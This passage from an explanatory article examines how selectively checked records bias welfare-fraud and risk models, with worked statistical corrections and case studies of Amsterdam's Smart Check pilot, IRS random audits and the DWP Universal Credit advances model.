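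The convergence theorem also requires a loss that curves upward everywhere in the parameters, as it does for logistic regression with a regularisation penalty. Rotterdam's 500 decision trees and the tree-based models that Wisconsin used don't meet this condition. The theorem further assumes that the data respond gradually to changes in the model. But if an office investigates everyone above a cutoff, a tiny change in a score can decide whether someone gets a home visit, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that such jumps can break the assumption. Retraining may still converge without these conditions, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

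The hardest constant to obtain is the sensitivity, $\varepsilon$. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real dataset that records how a population responded to a series of different models. Researchers instead assume a response and simulate it, as in the lending experiment. Collecting such data would mean deploying many models on people, which could be expensive or unethical. The results would also cover only the models the agency had tried.

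An agency could roughly estimate the slope from its own history. In the overpayment example, the prediction rises from 10% to 15% and the recorded rate from 15% to 17.5%, which gives the correct slope of 0.5. But if real overpayments also increased by one percentage point that year, the recorded rate would reach 18.5% and the slope would appear to be 0.7. The analyst would then expect retraining to settle at about 27%, when it would settle at 22%. Comparing similar people on either side of a cutoff avoids this problem, since changes over time affect both groups. But in Wisconsin, with four cohorts of pupils, even that method couldn't establish whether the high-risk label raised graduation rates at all.

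## Correcting bias with the records already held

Checking people at random costs money and means investigating many who have done nothing wrong, so an agency with distorted records will usually look first for a way to correct them. Statisticians have several methods for this, most of which rely on an assumption about how the agency chose its cases to make up for the missing outcomes. The data can't confirm that assumption, so someone who knows how the office worked has to judge it. Most of the methods also accept the recorded label for every case the agency checked, so they might help with Rotterdam's unrepresentative sample but not with Robodebt's false debts.

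### Counting some cases more than others

Suppose a benefit office has 800 claimants with steady pay and 200 with irregular pay. It randomly selects 80 steady earners and 100 irregular earners, checks their claims, and finds errors in 4 of the steady earners' claims and 20 of the irregular earners'. That makes 24 errors in 180 checked claims, or 13.3%. But irregular earners make up more than half of the checked claims and only a fifth of all claims, so this figure overstates the error rate across all claims.

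Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each checked case as many times as it takes to represent the similar cases that nobody checked. Let $\pi(x) = P(S=1 \mid X=x)$ be the chance that the agency checks someone with features $x$. Each checked case gets the weight $1/\pi(x)$, and the estimated error rate among all $n$ claimants is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{S_i\,Y_i}{\pi(x_i)}.$$

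Steady earners had a 10% chance of being checked, so each error found among them counts ten times. Irregular earners had a 50% chance, so each error found among them counts twice. With 4 errors found among steady earners and 20 among irregular earners, the estimate is $4 \times 10 + 20 \times 2 = 80$ errors, or 8% of the 1,000 claims.

This depends entirely on the chances of selection, which the analyst often has to estimate. Doubly robust estimation adds a model, $m(x)$, that predicts the error rate from the features. It starts with the model's prediction for everybody and uses the weighted checks to correct it:

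$$\hat p_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,m(x_i) + \frac{S_i}{\pi(x_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - m(x_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Suppose the model wrongly predicts a 10% error rate for everyone, or 100 errors in all. For the 80 steady earners the office checked, it predicts 8 errors, but the office found 4. For the 100 irregular earners the office checked, it predicts 10, but the office found 20. The corrected total is $100 - 4 \times 10 + 10 \times 2 = 80$, which is right. If instead the model is right and the selection chances are wrong, the predictions match the findings in both groups, so the correction is zero and the total is again 80. The corrected total is therefore right if either the model or the selection chances are right.

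Both techniques need overlap, which means every kind of claimant must have some chance of being checked. Where $\pi(x)$ is zero, no weight can replace the missing outcomes. If the agency checks one pensioner in 1,000, that person's result represents 1,000 people, so a single error can change the estimate substantially. The reasons for a check must also all be recorded, so that $c_1 = c_0$ among people with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* warns that this condition may fail when officials use "soft information", such as interviews or a history that nobody logged.

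(When both conditions hold, a flexible model trained only on the checked cases already learns the right error rate for each kind of claimant. Weighting still matters for overall rates, for simple models that can't fit every group well, and for measuring how often a model is wrong.)

### Hidden reasons for a check

Correcting for bias can make it worse when the reasons for checking some forms are hidden. Suppose another office receives 1,000 tidy application forms and 1,000 messy ones. In each group, 50 applicants have a partner they didn't declare, which nobody could tell from the form. Another 150 of the messy forms contain arithmetic mistakes. The office checks half of the messy forms at random and finds 100 errors, a rate of 20%. It checks a tidy form only after a tip-off from a neighbour. It receives 40 tip-offs, and 30 are right.

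A model trained on the checked forms will predict a 75% error rate for tidy forms and 20% for messy ones. But among the unchecked forms, only 20 of 960 tidy ones contain an error (2%), compared with 100 of 500 messy ones (20%), so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Weighting also makes the overall estimate worse. A tidy form appears to have had a 4% chance of being checked, so each checked tidy form gets a weight of 25, and the estimate comes to 950 errors in 2,000 forms (47.5%). The true number is 250 (12.5%). The estimate without weights would have been closer, at 24%.

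*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in medical data. Three models were trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had all had a catheter test of their arteries. The label was whether a stent or bypass followed. Among tested patients, the models had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Among untested patients, their AUROC for predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. Doctors had ordered the test for some patients with normal-looking ECGs because of symptoms or blood results that the models were not given.

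Part of the fall might come from the change of outcome, because a cardiac event isn't the same thing as a blocked artery. But models trained only on kinds of heart attack that show up on an ECG still scored 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. A benefit office could likewise train its model only on arithmetic mistakes, which the form can reveal. Tip-offs about partners would then no longer bias the model, but the office would need another way to find those partners.

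### Ranges in place of missing outcomes

An analyst who isn't willing to assume anything about the unchecked cases can still say how good or bad they could possibly be. The true error rate must lie in the range

$$P(S=1,\,Y=1)\ \le\ P(Y^*=1)\ \le\ P(S=1,\,Y=1) + P(S=0).$$

The error rate is lowest if every unchecked form is correct and highest if every one is wrong. The office with tidy and messy forms found 130 errors in 540 checks and left 1,460 forms unchecked, so its error rate is between 6.5% and 79.5%. This range contains the true rate but is too wide to use. If the analyst assumes that unchecked forms are no worse on average than checked ones, the upper end drops to 24%. That seems reasonable when officers choose forms that look suspicious, but it is again an assumption about how they chose.

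An agency can sometimes tell which of two rules is more accurate even when missing outcomes leave a wide range of possible error rates. Suppose it flags every claim of a certain kind. It has checked 900 of 1,000 such claims and found that 800 were correct. Even if all 100 unchecked claims contained errors, flagging would be wrong for 800 claims and not flagging would be wrong for 200. Not flagging is therefore more accurate whatever the missing outcomes are.

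*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, which first appeared in June 2026, turns this idea into a general test. It compares rules by their accuracy in each of two groups and by the difference between the shares they flag in each group. A rule is on the "frontier" if no other rule does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. To test an agency's current rule, the analyst fills in every missing label with that rule's prediction, which makes the rule look as good as possible. If another rule still beats it, a better rule exists whatever the missing labels are, and the paper shows how to construct one that is more accurate for both groups without widening the difference between the shares flagged. Such a test could matter in court. US employment law, for example, can forbid a selection procedure when a less discriminatory one would serve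 the employer just as well.

The test could expose needless suspicion but would rarely reveal errors that the agency overlooks. Changing the decision for a given kind of claimant is certain to improve accuracy only if checks have contradicted the current rule for more than half of all such claimants. That can happen among people the agency flags, because it then checks most of them, but not among people it leaves alone. The paper's October 2026 draft is purely theoretical, and software and applications are still in development.

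### Lenient and strict caseworkers

Cases are sometimes assigned to examiners by chance. If claims go to whichever examiner is free, each examiner sees roughly the same mix of people, so differences in their results come from the examiners themselves.

Suppose three examiners receive similar applications and approve 60%, 70% and 80% of them. A later review finds that 4%, 6% and 8% of the people they approved were ineligible. The ineligibility rate rises two points with each ten-point rise in approvals, so if that pattern holds, an examiner who approved everybody would have a rate of 12%. This is an estimate of the rate among all applicants, including those whom every examiner refused. By that estimate, 12 of every 100 applicants are ineligible, and the most lenient examiner approved 6.4 of them. The other 5.6 must be among the 20 people she refused, so about 72% of her refusals were wrong.

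But the answer depends on the shape of the line. If ineligibility rises faster near the end and reaches 20%, 13.6 of her 20 refusals were right and only 32% were wrong. Nothing in the records shows which figure is correct, because no examiner approved more than 80%.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this method on 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The courts had assigned these cases to 268 judges almost at random within each court and period. By extrapolating to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. Among those actually released, the rates were 27% and 34%.

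They then trained a model on the released defendants, without race as an input, and had it recommend releasing 73% of all defendants, the city's actual rate. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The gap would have been 1.2 points smaller if measured only among released defendants, whose outcomes were known, so selective labels hid only a small part of the disparity in this case.

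Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later built corrected models, described in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024). Correcting for the missing outcomes reduced the squared error of a simple linear model by about 12.5%, but barely changed its racial disparity, which came from the inputs. For instance, Black defendants were more likely to have a previous felony conviction than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Subtracting the corresponding racial difference from each of the 12 inputs removed the disparity, and the error was still 12.1% lower than in the original model.

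Arnold and colleagues suggest that researchers could also study benefits examiners' decisions in this way. The method would suit decisions where most people are approved. Some New York judges released 85% or more of defendants, so the researchers didn't have to extrapolate far to reach a release rate of 100%. Rotterdam investigated only about one welfare recipient in 30 each year, so an extrapolation from its busiest investigator would have to cover almost all recipients. The method also requires that examiners affect the outcome only through their decisions. If lenient examiners also explain the reporting rules better, the people they approve will make fewer mistakes as a result, and the extrapolation will be wrong.

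### Agreement among experts

Differences between caseworkers don't help where every caseworker makes the same decision. If they all dismiss a certain kind of report, the records contain no outcome for it, and weighting also fails because the chance of selection is zero. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* proposes treating that agreement as evidence that the decision may be right, since the people making it know the job.

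An agency rarely asks several people to decide the same case, so De-Arteaga and her co-authors infer agreement indirectly. They train a model to predict the caseworker's decision, $D$, and pick out cases where it is almost certain, for example where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. They then need to rule out that the certainty comes from a single person, such as the only worker on the night shift. For each worker, they calculate how much the prediction would move if that worker's past cases counted slightly more. A case stays in the agreed set, $\mathcal{A}$, if no small group of workers dominates the prediction or if changing the weights hardly moves it at all. The training label becomes

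$$Y^{\mathcal{A}} = \begin{cases} D & \text{for cases in } \mathcal{A},\\ Y & \text{for all other cases.}\end{cases}$$

They tested this on a child-maltreatment hotline, where the usual label is removal of the child from home. Hotline workers consistently sent some families for investigation although the children were unlikely to end up in care, perhaps because a home visit or other help could reduce the danger. A model trained on removals largely missed these cases, and training on the combined label made it significantly more precise at identifying them. But the evidence that these children were in danger is the workers' agreement with one another, so the test shows that the model learned what the workers believed, not that they were right.

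The method can tolerate some bias, but it fails when almost all the experts share a mistake, because the model copies it. If workers investigate 70% of reports about one group and 50% about another, neither decision is near-certain, so the model ignores both patterns. Carer's Allowance staff, by contrast, did not routinely average earnings. A model of their decisions would have found near-perfect agreement that a carer with a £230 week was overpaid, and the method would have kept that false label and treated it as more reliable. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest comparing how often the agreed decisions go against different groups, but they acknowledge that this can only hint at bias.

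Experts can also estimate an outcome that nobody will ever observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or another fatal problem had intervened, so no one knows whether they would have woken up. For earlier research, three to five specialists had reviewed each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery. When the researchers trained their model to agree more closely with the specialists, it generally became less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. They leave this trade-off to the people who use the model, since no one can check whether the specialists were right. A panel that reviewed old child-removal files would also be unable to check its estimates.

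### Fair on the checked cases only

Agencies often respond to bias by adjusting a model until it makes mistakes equally often in each group. If they measure the mistakes on selectively checked cases, the adjustment can itself be unfair.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 honest claimants with the same mixture of risk scores. In group A, the office checks 20% of claimants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores, which leaves most of the group unchecked. In group B, it checks half of the claimants at every score.

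| Honest claimants | Group A, all | Group A, checked | Group B, all | Group B, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | 700 | 140 | 700 | 350 |
| Medium score | 200 | 70 | 200 | 100 |
| High score | 100 | 90 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 |

If the model flags only high scores, it wrongly flags 100 honest people in each group, or 10%. But the analyst sees only the checked cases, in which the model flags 90 of 300 honest people in group A (30%) and 50 of 500 in group B (10%). To remove this apparent bias against group A, she also flags medium scores in group B. Both rates are now 30% in her data, but in the full population the model flags 10% of honest people in group A and 30% in group B.

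In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the inequality left after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". They prove that, under certain conditions, it falls on the same group that received less benefit of the doubt in the original data. An analyst can avoid it by weighting the checked cases to match the population before measuring error rates, provided there are no hidden reasons for the checks.

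Kallus and Zhou used records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a search for a weapon would find nothing, then adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people stopped in every racial group. When they weighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct, the figure stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

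The direction of this result is more believable than the exact numbers. The weights correct only for race and precinct, which is enough only if the people stopped in a precinct otherwise resemble everyone of the same race who lives there. But the model's inputs include the officer's reasons for suspicion, and most residents would have given an officer no such reason.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

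Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model from its old records. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of those it investigated.

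The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation.

Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than 50% of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label depended on subjective judgement.

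The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then looked again at the applications it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

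Whether the model was biased depended partly on the measure. Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

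The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. When these rates differ, no realistic model can equalise every measure. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of the wrongful investigations.

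To achieve that, the city reweighted the training data. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. A common version of this technique sets the weight for group $g$ and label $y$ to

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)},$$

which makes the label equally common in every group. Suppose 120 of 200 non-Western people and 400 of 800 Western people have the label. The overall rate is 52%, so each of the 120 cases gets a weight of 0.87 and together they count as 104, or 52% of 200.

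This formula resembles inverse-probability weighting, which undoes a known pattern of selection so that the sample matches the population. Amsterdam's weights instead reduced a difference between nationalities, whether it came from biased caseworkers, the way the city had picked its cases or real differences in the applications. They did not correct the mismatch between 50% and 7%.

In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city hadn't looked at parents. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selected cases better than staff did.

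The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. The model also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

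### The meaning of a score of 0.56

The high number of investigations has a likely explanation. As in Rotterdam, positive cases were far more common in the training data than they probably were among ordinary applicants, which makes the scores too high. When the base rate is the only thing that differs, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $q$ be the score, $r$ the base rate in the training data and $r'$ the base rate among applicants. The corrected probability $q'$ satisfies

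$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r'/(1-r')}{r/(1-r)}.$$

For a score of 0.56, $q/(1-q)$ is 1.27. With base rates of 50% and 7%, the last fraction is about 0.075. The product is 0.096, which corresponds to a probability of about 9% that an applicant just over the city's threshold would have been investigation-worthy. To select only people who were more likely than not to be investigation-worthy, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.93.

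The 7% is a doubtful base rate because it counts the people caseworkers chose to flag. By the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, which suggests the true rate is lower, but caseworkers must also have missed some problems among the other 93%. If the true rate were 3%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 4%, and if it were 15%, to a probability of 18%. The city would have had to investigate a random sample of applications to find the true rate.

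The formula also assumes that correct applications in the training data resembled correct applications in general. They probably didn't, because someone had found most of them suspicious enough to investigate. The model learned to distinguish correct from incorrect applications among suspicious ones, but was then used to score ordinary applications, which it had rarely or never seen in training.

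The base rate alone can't explain the reversed bias either, because correcting for it raises or lowers everyone's probability but leaves the ranking unchanged. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold, but that the new bias is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected, because they removed a difference that existed among people investigated in the past but not among applicants in 2023. Chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same relative gap would be harder to attribute to chance.

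### Two readings of the pilot

Some of the people who built Smart Check think the city gave up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out in the Pulitzer Center article that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold such systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. On this view, Amsterdam had a sampling problem and a badly set threshold, and both have known remedies.

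Critics objected long before the results came in. The Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 it nevertheless asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The argument has some force, because when fraud is that rare, even a fairly accurate model would flag mostly honest people. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether a city may use data about past behaviour to judge what people will do.

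The builders' account fits the excess of investigations well but the reversed bias less well, since the city had tested for bias, corrected it and tested again, and still couldn't predict what would happen with real applicants. One short pilot can't establish that every such model would fail, particularly when the city had never measured the true rate of problems among ordinary applications. But the objections about proportionality and about judging people by past data don't depend on the pilot, and they would apply even to a more accurate model.

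De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. The city's 3,400 investigation files would be little use for that, because they cover only people who had already come to the welfare office.

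## Collecting new labels with random samples and fresh decisions

Amsterdam could have investigated a random sample of ordinary welfare applications to learn how often they contained a problem. With random sampling, the agency knows each application's chance of being selected, so nobody has to guess how officials picked their cases. But the officials who check those cases still make the same mistakes as before. Sound labels require both a random sample and a correct decision on each case in it, and an agency usually has to pay for the two separately.

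### What a lottery repairs

In the notation used for selective labels, $c_1$ is the chance that the agency checks someone it overpaid, and $c_0$ the chance that it checks someone it paid correctly. A lottery makes the two equal by design, even if officials have suspicions they never wrote down. The rate of findings in the sample then estimates what the agency would record if it checked everybody:

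$$P(Y=1 \mid x,\,S=1) = P(Y=1 \mid x) = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p).$$

Staff who check a random sample still make wrongful findings at rate $a$ and miss cases at rate $b$. Suppose an agency has overpaid 2% of claimants, and its staff miss 20% of those cases and wrongly accuse 3% of everybody else. In a random sample of 3,000, they will catch 48 of the 60 real overpayments and make 88 false findings. The agency will estimate an overpayment rate of 4.5%, more than twice the true rate, with a margin of error of 0.7 points. Checking 30,000 people would shrink the margin to about 0.2 points but leave the estimate at 4.5%.

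Random tax audits also miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses whose profits count as their owners' income, according to *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021). The paper estimates that the top 1% of earners fail to report more than 20% of their income, and that six percentage points of this is sophisticated evasion that the audits don't detect. A model trained on the audits would therefore underestimate evasion by the rich, even though the tax agency chose the returns at random.

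### How many checks an agency needs

If an agency checks $n$ cases at random and the true rate is $p$, its estimate will fall within a margin $m$ of the truth about 95 times in 100, where

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Estimating a rate of 2% with a margin of error of half a percentage point takes about 3,000 checks, which would find around 60 cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. Population size hardly matters, so a city with 100,000 claimants needs nearly as many checks as a country with six million.

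To estimate the rate in a subgroup with the same precision, the agency needs a sample of 3,000 from that subgroup. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would supply only about 150 people and three findings to an overall sample of 3,000, and its margin of error would be about 2.2 points, which is larger than the rate itself. Comparing groups requires even larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 2%, the agency must check about 3,800 people in each group.

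Sixty positive examples are also very few for training a model with dozens of inputs, and collecting a thousand would take 50,000 random checks. An agency with a small random sample may do better using it to test a model and correct its scores.

### Random audits and mixed selection

The US tax agency, the IRS, has audited random samples of returns for decades to estimate the gap between the tax people owe and the tax they pay. The IRS gives some kinds of return a higher chance of selection than others and corrects for this with weights. Elzayn and colleagues used these audits to study racial disparities. The audits are so thorough that they have caused political trouble. The IRS cancelled a round planned for the mid-1990s after complaints about its cost and the burden on taxpayers, and resumed with a less intrusive version for the 2001 tax year.

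Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones and need the same examiners. A mixture of the two can both recover money and collect new labels. Suppose a benefit office has 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 contain errors. A model gives 2,000 claims a high score, and 20% of these contain errors, compared with 1.6% of the rest. The office can make 1,000 checks.

| Use of 1,000 checks | Errors found | Estimated error rate for all claims |
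|---|---|---|
| All on high scores | 200 | None, since the other claims go unchecked |
| All at random | 20 | 2%, ± 0.9 points |
| 700 on high scores, 300 on the rest, both at random | 145 | 2%, ± 1.4 points |

The mixture finds about three-quarters as many errors as full targeting and still gives an estimate for everybody. The estimate is rough because only about five of the errors come from low-scoring claims, and each of those five represents 327 claims.

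Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), who worked with the IRS, developed a more elaborate version in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Their method sorts returns into bins by how much unpaid tax a model expects to find, then samples randomly within each bin. Returns in higher bins are more likely to be selected, but every return has some chance. Because these probabilities are known, inverse-probability weights give an unbiased estimate of the tax gap. On real IRS data, the method brought in about as much revenue as methods that aim mainly for revenue. The agency can therefore use one set of audits to collect revenue and estimate the tax gap, although the estimate depends on how accurately examiners identify unpaid tax.

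### Universal Credit advances

Britain's DWP runs one of the few fraud models known to include a random control sample. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people, wait for their first payment and can ask for a repayable advance. DWP used to verify their circumstances face to face, but then began accepting applications online. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims, worth between £98 million and £147 million, had followed in around 18 months. DWP built the model in response. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, dates it to 2021, while Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* gives 2022.

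The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. DWP's public register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target variable as "based on historic Advances outcome data", so the model learned from what staff had decided about earlier requests. DWP withheld how much data it used, how it collected them and how representative they were, saying that publishing this could help fraudsters.

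High-risk requests go to a member of staff, who approves or declines them. DWP mixes in control cases, and the reviewer sees no score and doesn't know whether the model sent the case. This is a good defence against the tendency, described earlier, for reviewers to look harder at cases with high scores. It can't help if reviewers are wrong in the same way about everyone, or if something in the claim, such as a foreign name, makes them suspicious.

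DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment with a statistical annex, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. Reviewers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in the cases the model flagged as in the control sample. The annex describes that sample as a random draw of low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions" with a random draw of high-risk ones. If this meant half of each, the result would be impossible. Let $h$ be the share of high-risk requests that staff reject and $l$ the share of low-risk ones. The model's advantage over a half-and-half sample is

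$$\frac{h}{(h+l)/2} = \frac{2h}{h+l},$$

which can't exceed 2, even if staff reject no low-risk request at all. DWP must either have weighted the results or have drawn the same fraction of each group, which would make the sample resemble all requests.

The assessment also gives the ratio without the two rates behind it. The model would be 2.9 times as good as chance whether staff rejected 29% of flagged requests and 10% of control cases, or 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 people flagged would have done nothing wrong by DWP's own judgment.

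In December 2025 the department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that over three years the model had identified around 7,000 requests that staff went on to reject, directly saving less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is at most about £710 for each rejection. (Government Transformation puts the saving at £4.4 million.) The rejections averaged about 2,300 a year, equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, that DWP paid in 2024–25. Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the tool's cost, and DWP didn't say.

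In its assessment, DWP says the model contributed to "more than halving" advances fraud. Schofield estimated that this fraud cost £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that the decline is uncertain, and the model's direct savings are too small to explain most of it. Schofield said DWP's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud than the model's direct savings. He also told the committee that DWP has no formal random programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. This is surprising because DWP has a random control sample, and it suggests that the sample is too small or too narrow to measure the overall rate.

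### Which claimants the model flagged

The annex compares how often the model referred each group to staff and how often those referrals ended in a rejection, which DWP counts as a correct referral. In the table, a value of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
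| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The most extreme figure, for people aged 66 and over, deserves the least weight because they made only 0.1% of the requests. But the model also referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and was right about them only slightly more than half as often. For non-UK nationals, the difference in correct referrals was too small to distinguish from chance. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups and promised to retrain it to reduce the mismatches by age and nationality. But it found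 "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running.

Per thousand requests, the model referred couples 83% as often as single people, but its referrals included only about 20% as many cases to reject. If 40% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 10% of those of couples were. DWP's test raises no concern about this result because it only checks that the referral rate and the rate of correct referrals move in the same direction, and both were lower for couples.

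Economists often use a different test, which measures only whether referrals are correct equally often in each group. If they are, the model has probably applied about the same standard of evidence to everyone. The results of this test are fairly good for non-UK nationals and bad for couples and older people. But both tests rely on the reviewers' decisions being correct. If reviewers rejected requests with foreign documents more readily, referrals of non-UK nationals would look more accurate than they were. To find out whether this happened, someone would have to decide a sample of those requests again.

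DWP could analyse only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's optional questions about the others. According to Trendall, Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, later investigated the model. Its report, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), states that DWP showed the IMA classified information and satisfied it that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. The IMA closed the case in August 2026 without further action. This rules out the simplest explanation for the 2.27, that the model used nationality directly, so other inputs must have produced the gap, much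 as variables that correlate with race did in US tax audits.

DWP has since written to the Public Accounts Committee about an effectiveness assessment of the model, in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated July and published in September. Retraining the model could help or hurt, depending on the data. If DWP retrains mostly on requests that the old model flagged, it will create the feedback loop described earlier. Adding the control cases to the training data would weaken that loop, provided they are weighted correctly.

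### A second model for case reviews

DWP is also testing a model on a much larger group, people already receiving Universal Credit. A Targeted Case Review checks whether they get the right amount, and Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* notes that the amount may be too low as well as too high. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was trying out AI to choose claims for these reviews, with staff making every decision. Researchers warned that the AI might disadvantage some claimants.

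Four weeks earlier, Lilian Greenwood had answered a parliamentary question about AI referrals on DWP's behalf. She said the department doesn't use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (Spencer and Greenwood, 2026, *Social Security Benefits*). The two statements are compatible if neither a case review nor a check on an advance counts as a fraud investigation. The question also asked for outcomes by protected characteristic, which the answer didn't provide.

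DWP lacks a random sample for advances but already has one for Universal Credit as a whole. It examines randomly chosen claims to estimate fraud and error, including underpayments. According to NAO's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), such sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26. DWP could therefore train, or at least test, a model for case reviews on claims that nobody had selected out of suspicion.

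### Deciding old cases again

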